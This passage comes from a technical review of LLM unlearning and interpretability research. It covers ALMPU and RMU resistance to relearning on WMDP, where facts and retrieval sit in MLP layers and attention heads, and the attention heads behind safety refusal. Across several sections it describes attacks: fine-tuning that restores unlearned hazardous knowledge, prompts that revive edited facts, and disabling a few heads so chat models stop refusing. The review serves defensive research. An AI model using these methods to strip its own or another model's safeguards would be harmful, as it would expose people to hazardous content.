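After training on 10 samples, RMU has lost 54% of its original effect and ALMPU only 10%. After 50 samples, RMU has lost 98% and ALMPU 80%. ALMPU therefore delays the return of the knowledge, but most of it still comes back.

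The last two rows suggest that perturbation helps wherever it is applied, so the delay may not depend entirely on the choice of heads. Adding perturbation to gradient ascent in every layer raised the unlearning effect by 8.8 points after 5 samples and 7.8 points after 10, but the benefit had nearly gone by 50. Earlier research suggests the same. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) made a model's unlearning of the Harry Potter books more robust by perturbing its internal activations during training. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports a similar improvement on WMDP for RMU and two other methods, without selecting any heads. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly.

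ALMPU had no advantage over RMU when the further training used unrelated text, the threat that the paper's introduction emphasises. After training on 500 Wikipedia samples, ALMPU scored 68.1 and RMU 68.5. RMU was already robust in this test, so ALMPU had little room to improve on it.

RMU also resisted retraining better in these experiments than in earlier ones. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that training on just five examples from the forget set restored nearly all of the model's original performance. Tian and Zhou attribute the difference to the format of the data. Łucki and colleagues trained on questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from the papers, while Tian and Zhou trained on the papers themselves, which they consider a fairer comparison because the unlearning methods use the same format. That is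 reasonable for ranking methods, but an attacker would use whichever format works best, and these results don't show how well ALMPU would resist training on the more effective question-and-answer format.

All four of the paper's tables report the unlearning effect, but none gives an MMLU score or another measure of what the model can still do. A low WMDP score could therefore mean that the model has lost its general abilities too. *SAUL* (2026) compares several unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B after tuning them to forget roughly the same amount, and their MMLU accuracy ranges from 41.4% to 53.5%. The paper's results don't show whether ALMPU would be near the top or bottom of such a range.

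### Chosen heads against random heads

The comparison most relevant to the hypothesis changes only which heads ALMPU disturbs. The figures are again unlearning effects, measured after further training on 0, 25 and 50 samples.

| Heads disturbed | 0 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by score | 70.1 | 53.4 | 42.2 |
| All | 63.9 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Random 75% | 64.3 | 52.2 | 40.3 |
| Random 50% | 67.8 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
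| Random 25% | 69.2 | 45.1 | 38.2 |

Tian and Zhou see a trade-off in the results for randomly selected heads. Perturbing more heads makes the unlearning more robust but initially weaker. The heads chosen by the score avoid this trade-off. Perturbing them makes the unlearning initially about as strong as perturbing a random quarter of the heads, and about as robust as perturbing the full set. No random selection does both. If this result is reliable, the score identifies good heads to perturb, which is what the method requires.

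How reliable is it? With 1,273 biology questions, a score near 70% or 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1273}} \approx 1.3 \text{ to } 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.9 points, so a gap below roughly 3.8 could easily be due to chance. (All the models answered the same questions, which probably lowers this threshold somewhat, but working out by how much would require their answers to each question.) The chosen heads lead a random quarter by 0.9 points at the start, 8.3 after 25 samples and 4.0 after 50. The 8.3-point lead is convincing and the 4.0-point lead is borderline. The chosen heads also lead the full set by a convincing 6.2 points at the start. They then trail it by 1.4 points after 25 samples and 0.9 after 50, but these gaps could easily be due to chance.

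Sampling error accounts only for which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Results also vary between training runs and, here, with which random heads were chosen. Tian and Zhou report one number per cell and no seeds. *SAUL* lists spreads of up to 1.2 points on the biology questions for this model, before any further training. Variation of that size raises the threshold to about 5 points. The leads of 8.3 and 6.2 points still exceed it, as does a 5.8-point lead over a random 75% of heads at the start, but the 4.0-point lead over a random quarter after 50 samples does not.

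The more serious omission is $K$, the number of chosen heads. If ALMPU matched the result of disturbing all 32 heads in a layer by disturbing only 4, that would be strong evidence of concentration. If it disturbed 24 of the 32, it should be compared with disturbing a random 75% of heads, and after 25 samples the chosen heads did only 1.2 points better than that.

The results for randomly chosen heads don't settle whether the benefit is concentrated in a few heads. Judging by its results at 20 and 30 samples, RMU without any perturbation would be at about 38 after 25. Perturbing the chosen heads raises this by about 15 points and perturbing a random quarter raises it by about 7, so random selection gives nearly half of the benefit. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. If 4 of the 32 heads provided the whole benefit, a random quarter would include one of them on average,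 and would therefore provide a quarter of the benefit on average, just as it would if all 32 contributed equally. But with concentrated benefits, the results would vary more, with some random draws working very well and others hardly at all. Repeating the random selection 20 times would have revealed this, and would have required little beyond computing time.

It is also unclear which layers the chosen heads come from. Tian and Zhou state that all the heads in this comparison come from the layer that RMU uses. But the row for the chosen heads matches ALMPU's main results exactly, and they describe ALMPU as protecting areas that span several layers. If the chosen heads are all in layer 7, the experiment tests concentration only among that layer's 32 heads, not the other 992. If they come from several layers, the comparison confounds the choice of heads with the choice of layers.

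### Does the location of the perturbation matter?

A second comparison moves the perturbation to different parts of the model.

| Layers disturbed | 0 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.1 | 47.2 | 37.8 |
| Middle | 68.2 | 49.8 | 39.2 |
| Late | 69.4 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| All | 64.5 | 50.8 | 41.1 |
| Chosen heads | 70.1 | 53.4 | 42.2 |

The chosen heads rank first in every column, and Tian and Zhou take this as validating the claim that specific components process harmful knowledge. After further training, the heads clearly lead the late layers, by 11.9 and 5.8 points. They also clearly lead the early layers after 25 samples, by 6.2 points. Their leads over the middle layers are 1.9, 3.6 and 3.0 points, which could all be due to chance.

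The results for the early layers don't fit the hypothesis well. The paper doesn't define its three layer groups, but if they are rough thirds of the model, the early group includes layers 5 to 9 and therefore the whole high-scoring cluster. Disturbing this group would then disturb every supposed bottleneck head in the cluster, yet it works no better than disturbing the middle layers, where the heatmap shows no hotspot. Tian and Zhou could reply that disturbing so many other heads at the same time does harm, as the drop at 0 samples suggests. That is possible, but the comparison would then depend on how many heads are disturbed as well as where they are.

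Perturbing the late layers gives a weak result, with an unlearning effect of 36.4 after 50 samples, against 36.1 for plain RMU. No theory about where knowledge is stored is needed to explain this, because the late layers come after layer 7 and perturbing them can't affect the RMU loss. Perturbing the middle layers should give a similarly weak result if they also come after layer 7, but the effect held up much better after 25 samples, at 49.8. Either the perturbations work in a way that the paper doesn't describe, or the results vary a lot between runs.

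Other researchers have found that the best layer depends on the model and on what they measure. Li and colleagues' search chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), which used a variant of RMU in an unlearning competition, found that the middle layers balanced forgetting and retention well, but preferred later layers because they left the model less open to tests of whether particular texts had been in its training data. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations, without changing any weights. The choice of layer mattered more for those questions than for a benchmark of memorised facts about individual entities. So the location of an intervention affects unlearning, but the best location needn't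 be where the knowledge is.

Tian and Zhou also used the logit lens to measure the model's accuracy on the biology questions at each of its 32 blocks. In the original model, accuracy spikes in blocks 17 to 22, which they call the knowledge-rich region. Łucki and colleagues had likewise found that correct answers became readable at layer 19. The knowledge-rich region is at least eight layers after the cluster of high-scoring heads, and Tian and Zhou don't explain how the two findings fit together.

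The findings about the early heads and the later spike could be compatible. Heads in layers 5 to 9 might gather the words that identify the subject, and later layers might supply the facts. Alternatively, the model might already have the answer in a form that the logit lens can't show, and the spike might mark the point where it converts that answer into the letter A, B, C or D. In either case, the early heads could still be essential. Testing this would require ablating them in the original model and checking whether the answers in blocks 17 to 22 disappear, which Tian and Zhou did not do.

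## Do attention heads store facts or fetch them?

In 2022 and 2023, researchers studying harmless facts about landmarks, athletes and companies concluded that models answer questions in stages. In their account, the MLP layers store the facts and the attention heads fetch them, so a head could be essential to an answer without storing any of it. This division may not be strict, because some heads' weights also seem to link particular subjects to particular answers.

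### Following one fact through a model

To complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", a model has to combine the subject, the Colosseum, with the relation, being in a country. These are at different positions, and the model makes its prediction at a third, the last token, "of". Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so when the model processes "Colosseum", it has no access to the word "country". Anything it looks up there has to serve questions about the building's city or age as well.

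Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where this lookup happens. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers put back one recorded vector, at one layer and one token, and let the model continue from there. If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the noisy run, the indirect effect of the restored vector is

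$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{restored}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored the output of a single component at that token, an MLP layer recovered up to 6.6 points and an attention layer only 1.6. Attention was more important at the last token of the prompt.

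The researchers also froze the MLP outputs at the subject in their noisy state and then restored the residual stream below them. Restoring the lowest layers no longer recovered the answer, so their effect depended on the MLP layers above. Freezing the attention outputs did not have a comparable effect. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

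To test this, they changed one weight matrix in one middle MLP layer so that the vector for "Space Needle" would retrieve Paris instead of Seattle. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, such edits produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. The result shows that a single MLP layer can hold an association. It is weaker evidence that the original association was in that layer, since a new entry could override an old one held elsewhere.

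Causal tracing also has a limitation, which *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the third run, only the input is damaged, and the model's weights still encode the fact. The restored vector may only identify the building as the Colosseum, with later layers supplying "Italy". A large indirect effect therefore doesn't prove that the restored vector already contained the answer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the later steps of factual recall in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. In their main experiment, they blocked the last token's attention to chosen earlier tokens, in one band of neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability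 of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So the last token takes in the relation first, then the information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains by then. They applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and measured what share of the 50 top-ranked tokens came from Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that the early MLP layers add most of the information about a subject to its vector.

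The researchers then checked whether the model's final answer was the top-ranked token in any attention layer's output at the last token. In GPT-2 XL, it was for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When the answer ranked first in an attention layer's output, it ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads were not just passing on the subject's most prominent property.

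On this account, the early MLP layers add associations such as Rome and Italy to the vector at "Colosseum". The words "in the country of" then affect the vector at "of", and heads in later layers use that vector to select Italy from those associations.

Heads in early layers may instead recognise names that span several tokens. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gave this explanation after repeating the causal tracing on GPT-J and finding that attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject. Tian and Zhou's high-scoring heads in layers 5 to 9 of Zephyr-7B could plausibly have the same role, since the names of pathogens and chemicals often break into many tokens. A head that assembles such names would help the model handle hazardous text without storing any hazardous knowledge.

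### Several heads each supply part of the answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at the last step and found that no single head does the whole job. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and measured how much each head directly raises the logit of a token. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could also divide this contribution by its source. With $w_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$ and the notation of the first section, the contribution of one head from position $j$ to the prediction at position $i$ is approximately

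$$c_j(t) = w_t^\top W_O\, A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Some heads, called subject heads, get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. In the Colosseum example, they raise the logits of "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads do the reverse, and raise the logits of "Italy", "Spain" and other countries whatever the building is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the logits of answers of the right type.

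Subject heads can contribute information that is irrelevant to the prompt. One of them raised the score for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads seem to be largely unaffected by the subject. Patching the outputs of the top few did not reduce performance on average, although the researchers suspect that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

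An invented example shows how two groups of heads can single out an answer together when neither does so alone. Suppose the subject heads together add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads together add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". If the vocabulary contains only these three tokens, the softmax gives the following probabilities.

| Heads at work | Italy | Rome | Spain |
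|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads only | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Relation heads only | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Both | 79% | 11% | 11% |

Ablating either group in this example would turn a confident answer into a tie, so both groups would look necessary, even though the relation heads carry no information about the Colosseum. The same could happen with hazardous text. A head that makes virus names in general more likely would help a model predict a veterinary textbook as much as a paper on bioweapons. A head with a high score on the forget set could be of this kind, or it could supply hazardous facts.

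Chughtai and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that each fact passes through one head. They don't show that heads store facts, because MLP layers have already added information to the vectors that the subject heads read at the subject's position.

### Can a head's weights hold facts?

In principle they can. Meng and colleagues treated an MLP weight matrix as an associative memory, a matrix that returns a particular output vector when it receives a particular input vector. The same mathematics applies to a head. Once a head attends to a token, it multiplies the vector there by $M = W_O W_V$. Suppose $k_1, \dots, k_n$ are the vectors for $n$ subjects, all of length one and at right angles to one another, and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the vectors that would raise the right answers. If training produced the matrix

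$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

then $M k_j = v_j$ for every subject $j$, because $k_i^\top k_j$ is zero unless $i = j$. The head would then supply the answer from its own weights, and the vector at the subject's position would only have to identify the subject.

In a head with 128 dimensions, $M$ has a rank of at most 128, so if the answer vectors are linearly independent, it can reproduce at most 128 of these pairs exactly. But for a language model to predict the answer, the right token only has to score higher than the others, and many subjects share an answer, as all the buildings in Italy do. A head could therefore store many more than 128 facts approximately.

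Geva and colleagues found signs of such memories in trained models. They converted each head's matrix $M$ into a table listing, for every vocabulary token, the tokens that the head would raise most after attending to it. In 30.2% of the cases where an attention layer had extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's table listed the answer among the top ten tokens for one of the subject's tokens. The heads that appeared most often in these matches held hundreds of such pairs, although a head in GPT-2 XL has only 64 dimensions.

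This is the most direct evidence that heads hold facts, but it has two weaknesses. First, the table applies a head to raw token embeddings, whereas a head in the running model receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. Second, the embeddings themselves contain some facts. For the best-scoring token in each subject's name, an average of 19.3% of the 50 nearest tokens in GPT-2 XL were related to the subject. A head that turns the embedding of a name into the right answer may therefore be decoding information already in the embedding.

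The pairs were also spread over 150 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. A model might store facts about bioweapons in fewer heads than it uses for general knowledge, but this result gives no reason to expect it.

The view that facts are stored mainly in the MLP layers still guides practical work. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes a fact by changing the second weight matrix of chosen MLP layers, so that the vector for a sensitive subject leads to a neutral output, such as an end-of-text marker. The paper adopts this view of storage from earlier editing research, so its method applies the theory more than it tests it.

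### When an old answer comes back

If an edit changes the MLP weights and the old fact later returns, some of the information needed to produce it must have survived the edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such cases, which they call superficial editing, in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In one example, they changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC. The edited model gave the new answer to the plain prompt, but could return to the old one when the word "Apple" was repeated ten times before the prompt. Their other two attacks began the prompt with a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer or a question containing it.

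With the Wikipedia attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after edits with Meng and colleagues' method, and in 73% after edits with the newer AlphaEdit. These rates overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases where an attack had already worked against at least one of three editing methods.

They then applied the logit lens to the output of every head at the last token. Some heads in later layers gave the old answer a high probability. Zeroing every head that gave it more than 10% reduced the edited model's average probability for the old answer from 57% to 36%, and raised its average for the new answer from 16% to 21%. These heads contribute to the old answer's return, but well over half of its probability remained without them.

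To look inside the heads, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Applied to a head's output matrix, it gives

$$W_O\, z = \sum_i \left(\sigma_i\, b_i^\top z\right) u_i$$

where $z$ is the head's result before the output projection. Each part measures how far $z$ points along one fixed direction $b_i$, scales the result by $\sigma_i$, and writes it along another fixed direction $u_i$, called a left singular vector. In a head with 128 dimensions, the top 5% of these vectors is about six.

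For one head in layer 27, a combination of the top 5% of its vectors had the old answer among its five highest-ranked tokens in 64% of cases, and the new answer in under 5%. For a head in layer 23, the old answer was among the top five in only 6% of cases. Removing the selected vectors from the heads as the model ran lowered the probability of the old answer from 61% to 53%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 49%.

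Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and vectors "encapsulate the original knowledge". Their comparison between old and new answers doesn't establish this. They selected the vectors by how much each one raised the old answer, so a combination of those vectors should decode to the old answer more often than to the new one.

A more basic objection is that every attack prompt contains the old answer. After ten repetitions of "Apple", a head that copies words from earlier in the text will raise "Apple" even if its weights hold no information about Tim Cook. The experiments with removed heads and vectors show that these components affect the output, but they can't show whether a head stores the answer or copies it from the prompt.

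This objection applies less to the paper's extension to unlearning. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget each of 50 subjects separately, and kept questions that the resulting models declined to answer. They then searched automatically for strings of text that made the model answer when added to a question. This left 50 examples on 26 subjects. The most active heads were again mainly in later layers. Removing the top 5% of their singular vectors reduced the probability of the old answer from 54% to 35%, and removing 10% reduced it to 29%.

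Here the answer need not be in the prompt, so copying is a less likely explanation, although the search could have found strings that hint at the answer. The result suggests that late heads still deliver supposedly forgotten facts, but it doesn't show whether the heads store those facts or pass them on from MLP layers.

An earlier experiment bears on that choice. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) made two chat models with about 7 billion parameters forget well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, and then restored parts of the original models. They measured how much closer each restoration brought the model's logits to the original ones, on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 full recovery. Each neuron in an MLP layer has an activation, which varies with the input, and an output vector, which is fixed in the weights and is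 usually thought to hold the knowledge.

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning by fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. Restoring the output vectors, five layers at a time, gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the outputs of attention layers gave at least 0.3 in the middle of the model and more than 0.4 in deeper layers. Restoring the neurons' activations in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring both these activations and the attention outputs raised the peak score above 0.9.

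The near-zero score supports them, because it means that changes to the output vectors account for almost none of the forgetting. The high scores are harder to interpret. Output vectors are weights, but the restored attention outputs and MLP activations came from the original model as it answered the question, so they may have contained parts of the answer. Even so, restoring the MLP activations made more difference than restoring the attention outputs, so if unlearning disrupts retrieval, attention heads are only part of the retrieval system.

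### Forming an answer and reading it out

Kim and colleagues avoided their own objection to causal tracing by putting the restored vector into a model that had never learned the fact. They used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one copy on all the authors and the other, which they call the oracle, on all except those to be forgotten. At each token of an answer, they copied the first model's residual stream at the last position after a given layer into the same place in the oracle.

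Without help, the oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. With the borrowed vector, it predicted all of them. We would expect this near the last layer, where the vector is almost a finished prediction, so the important question is how early the transfer starts to work. Kim and colleagues define each token's boundary as the earliest layer at which the transfer succeeds and keeps succeeding at every later layer. The model forms the answer up to that boundary, and the remaining layers only read it out, which even the oracle can do.

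The boundary often came well before the last layer, and it varied widely from token to token. Kim and colleagues built their unlearning method, TULIP, on this finding. For each token, TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens and trains the model so that its vector at that layer no longer points towards the forgotten answer. When they applied the same training at one fixed layer for all the authors to be forgotten, no layer worked as well. RMU also improved when they let its layer vary with the input. The score for how closely its answers resembled the oracle's rose from 0.09 to 0.39 out of 1. Both comparisons come from single training runs.

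TULIP also reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU reduced it to 45.2% in the same comparison. But Kim and colleagues measured how much the boundary varied only for invented authors and only by layer. The boundary might vary less for hazardous biology, and different heads in the same layer might be involved in different answers.

If the boundary varies this much between tokens, a short list of late heads would miss answers that form early. A head that brings a missing fact to the last position must do so by the boundary. If the boundary is at layer 12 for one token and at layer 25 for another, heads above layer 12 can't supply the first fact, although they may supply the second.

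The heads in layers 5 to 9 could avoid this problem and contribute to every answer, provided that the boundaries all come after them. But at that depth a model is probably still identifying the subject, which it also has to do for harmless subjects. Early heads are therefore better candidates for a shared route, but that route is less likely to be used only by hazardous content.

### How much room does a head have?

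The number of weights in a head sets a rough limit on what it could store. Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 32 heads of 128 dimensions in each layer. Each head has its own query and output matrices, but groups of four heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The MLP in each layer has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336.

| Part of one layer | Weights (millions) |
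|---|---|
| Query matrices, 32 heads | 16.8 |
| Output matrices, 32 heads | 16.8 |
| Key and value matrices, 8 groups | 8.4 |
| All attention | 41.9 |
| MLP layer | 176.2 |
| One head's own query and output matrices | 1.05 |
| Key and value matrices shared by four heads | 1.05 |

The MLP has about four times as many weights as all the attention in the same layer, and about 168 times as many as a single head has, not counting weights it shares with other heads. That makes it the more natural place for a large store of facts, but the hazardous ones might not take much space. Specifying one token from Mistral's 32,000-token vocabulary takes about 15 bits. If we assume, only for scale, that each of the 524,288 weights in one head's output matrix holds one usable bit, the matrix could specify roughly 35,000 single-token answers. The head's narrow channel would make some of that space hard to use,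 but WMDP has only 1,273 biology questions, so lack of space doesn't rule out storage in a few heads.

The number of weights also doesn't show where the model stored facts during training. Weights in an MLP layer may be used for grammar or arithmetic, and an attention head may use nearly all of its weights to determine which tokens it attends to.

The shared matrices also make it harder to say that a fact is in one particular head. All four heads in a group use the same value vectors, though each weights the tokens differently and has its own output matrix. If part of a fact is in the value matrix, all four heads share it. Rewriting the value weights of 20 bottleneck heads, each in a different group, would also change the value vectors used by 60 other heads. Ablation doesn't have this side effect because it changes only the ablated head's output.

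### How a head can be a bottleneck for facts it does not hold

Because MLP layers can't move information between positions, "Italy" can't get from the token "Colosseum" to "of" unless some head carries it. Similarly, when a question names a virus, MLP layers may recall the virus's properties at the end of its name, but the model needs them later, where it writes the answer. Attention as a whole is therefore a bottleneck for recalled facts, even if every fact is stored in the MLP layers.

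Research on harmless facts gives little reason to think that any single head is the only route by which a fact reaches the output. Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL for all 225 heads in nine neighbouring layers at once, and the probability of the answer still fell by at most about 60%. Without any blocking, the final answer ranked first in the outputs of an average of 2.15 attention layers per prompt, so many facts seem to have more than one route.

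Obscure facts might have fewer routes than famous ones. These experiments can't settle that, since they used only prompts that the models completed correctly, and most needed only a one-word answer. WMDP's questions are longer and offer four possible answers, so a model may only have to recognise the right one, which could depend on different heads.

If a model relied on one attention head to retrieve facts about a virus, disabling that head would still leave the facts in the model's activations at the virus's name. Relearning would only require training another head to retrieve them, which should take far fewer examples than teaching the facts again.

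## Are the heads behind refusal the same as those that carry harmful knowledge?

In some chat models, disabling a handful of attention heads is enough to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. This is the best-known head-level result in AI safety, and it is evidence against the idea that harmful knowledge sits in a few heads, though it is easy to mistake for evidence in favor. A model that can answer a harmful request without those heads must get the content of its answer from somewhere else.

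### A score for each head's effect on refusal

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, proposed a score that several later studies take up. For a harmful request $x$, let $p(t \mid x)$ be the model's probability for each possible next token $t$, and let $p_{-h}(t \mid x)$ be the same probability with head $h$ disabled. The head's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

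$$\mathrm{score}(h, x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_{-h}(t \mid x)}$$

The score is zero if disabling the head changes nothing, but it counts any change in the prediction, not only a change from refusing to complying. Zhou and colleagues reason that refusals all begin in much the same way, so a large change probably means a move away from refusal. But a head would also score high if disabling it made the model write nonsense. *SafeSeek* (2026) restates the score as how much the probability of refusal falls, which at least ignores changes that leave refusal as likely as before.

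Zhou and colleagues disabled each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat separately. A minority had much effect on refusal, and most had almost none. The model normally refused nearly all of the harmful test requests, but it answered most of them without its most important head. Its results on five ordinary tests of reading and reasoning changed little. This is much better evidence of concentration than a heatmap of sensitivity scores, because the researchers disabled heads and observed the model's behaviour.

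The result depends on how Zhou and colleagues disabled the head. One method disrupted the head's choice of tokens to read, and the other shrank its output almost to nothing. For heads chosen for their importance across a whole set of requests, the first method had a large effect, while the second raised the rate of harmful answers by about two percentage points on one set and not at all on another. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads barely overlapped. Zhou and colleagues suspect that other parts of the model compensate when a head's output is shrunk. If so, refusal doesn't strictly depend on that head. A head that reads the wrong tokens still writes something to the residual stream, and this may disrupt later layers more than a near-zero output would.

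They also replaced the attention weights in Llama-2's chat version with those of the original model, which had no safety training. The hybrid refused almost as reliably as the chat model. So the heads that refusal depends on seem to have been useful for it before safety training, perhaps because they pick out features of a request that later layers use.

Such heads could also be a route for hazardous content, but they can't be the only route for the subject of the request. If they were, a model without them would have no information about the subject and could not give a relevant answer.

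### Different methods find different heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly they write along a refusal direction. They took this direction, $r$, from the difference between the average residual stream on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. If $o_h$ is a head's output at the last token of the prompt, its score is

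$$s_h = \frac{\lvert o_h \cdot r \rvert}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

They applied the score to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The top heads in Llama-2 were largely the same across 50 harmful prompts. Disabling 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads, or about 5%, made it answer instead of refusing. "A few" fits this result less well than it fits Zhou and colleagues' work, where one to three heads were enough. Disabling around 200 heads made the models' answers very short or incoherent.

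The two studies also found the heads in different layers. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and upper layers, and note that Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early layers. A likely reason is that Huang and colleagues' score measures only how much a head directly writes the refusal direction. An early head that supplies information to later heads would get a low score, even if refusal failed without it.

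Huang and colleagues' score ignores sign, as ALMPU's does, so it can also pick out heads that push against refusal. Such heads may well exist, since *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a small fraction of heads works against refusal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

Because the direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, it may also capture the model's recognition of harm, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a similar separation among attention heads. When refusal fails, some heads become less active while others stay active, and signals of harmfulness in the middle layers remain strong.

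Recognition of unsafe text can also be concentrated in a small share of heads. *LongGuard* (2026) studied six guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, and measured how much their heads attended to an unsafe passage inside a longer harmless text. The top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of this attention, but no single head accounted for more than 3%. A guard model can find a dangerous passage without any knowledge beyond what the passage contains, so this result is not direct evidence about stored knowledge.

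### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues regard the concentration as a weakness, because an attacker has to get past only a small part of the model. Their remedy is a form of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. During training on harmful instructions, they multiply the output of each head by

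$$m_h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } \beta \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-\beta} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, each head is switched off in half of training passes and doubled in the other half, so its average output stays the same. If refusal needed three particular heads, all three would be present in only one training pass in eight, and the model would do better by learning to refuse without relying on them.

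The training data are each model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions and to a sample of ordinary ones. The researchers use dropout only on the harmful instructions, and they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}^{\beta = 0.5} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}^{\beta = 0}$$

where each term is the loss on one set of responses. The second term is there to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. They apply dropout in every layer, because choosing layers from their own maps of important heads might tie the method to one model.

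After this training, the rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly as they disabled more heads. The table gives their other results in per cent, before and after training. The figures for harmful answers show the range across four kinds of adversarial prompt, and the last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Model | Harmful answers | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
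|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100 → 0–1 | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3 | 74–100 → 0–1 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen | 81–100 → 0–2 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100 → 1–21 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

The improvement is large, and the last column shows that it did not come from refusing more requests of every kind. But these figures compare the trained models with the originals, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on harmful instructions rather than from dropout. A model given the same training without dropout would be a better comparison.

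Refusal became less concentrated while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points. Training partly determines how many heads refusal depends on, and that number can change without much effect on what a model knows. MMLU covers general knowledge, so this is only indirect evidence about hazardous facts.

### What a harmful answer shows about knowledge

If a model correctly answers a question about a pathogen after a researcher disables its refusal heads, those heads are not bottleneck heads for that fact, regardless of how the researcher found them. They may hold a copy of the answer, but they can't be the only place the model stores it or the only route by which it reaches the output.

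An answer shows harmful knowledge only if it is correct, and the experiments on refusal don't establish that. They classify answers as harmful or harmless, so a useless answer can count as harmful. Huang and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3, with 50 heads disabled, responds enthusiastically to a request about poisoning food. The first step of its answer recommends paprika, garlic powder and dried oregano. The model has stopped refusing, but this part of the answer contains no hazardous knowledge.

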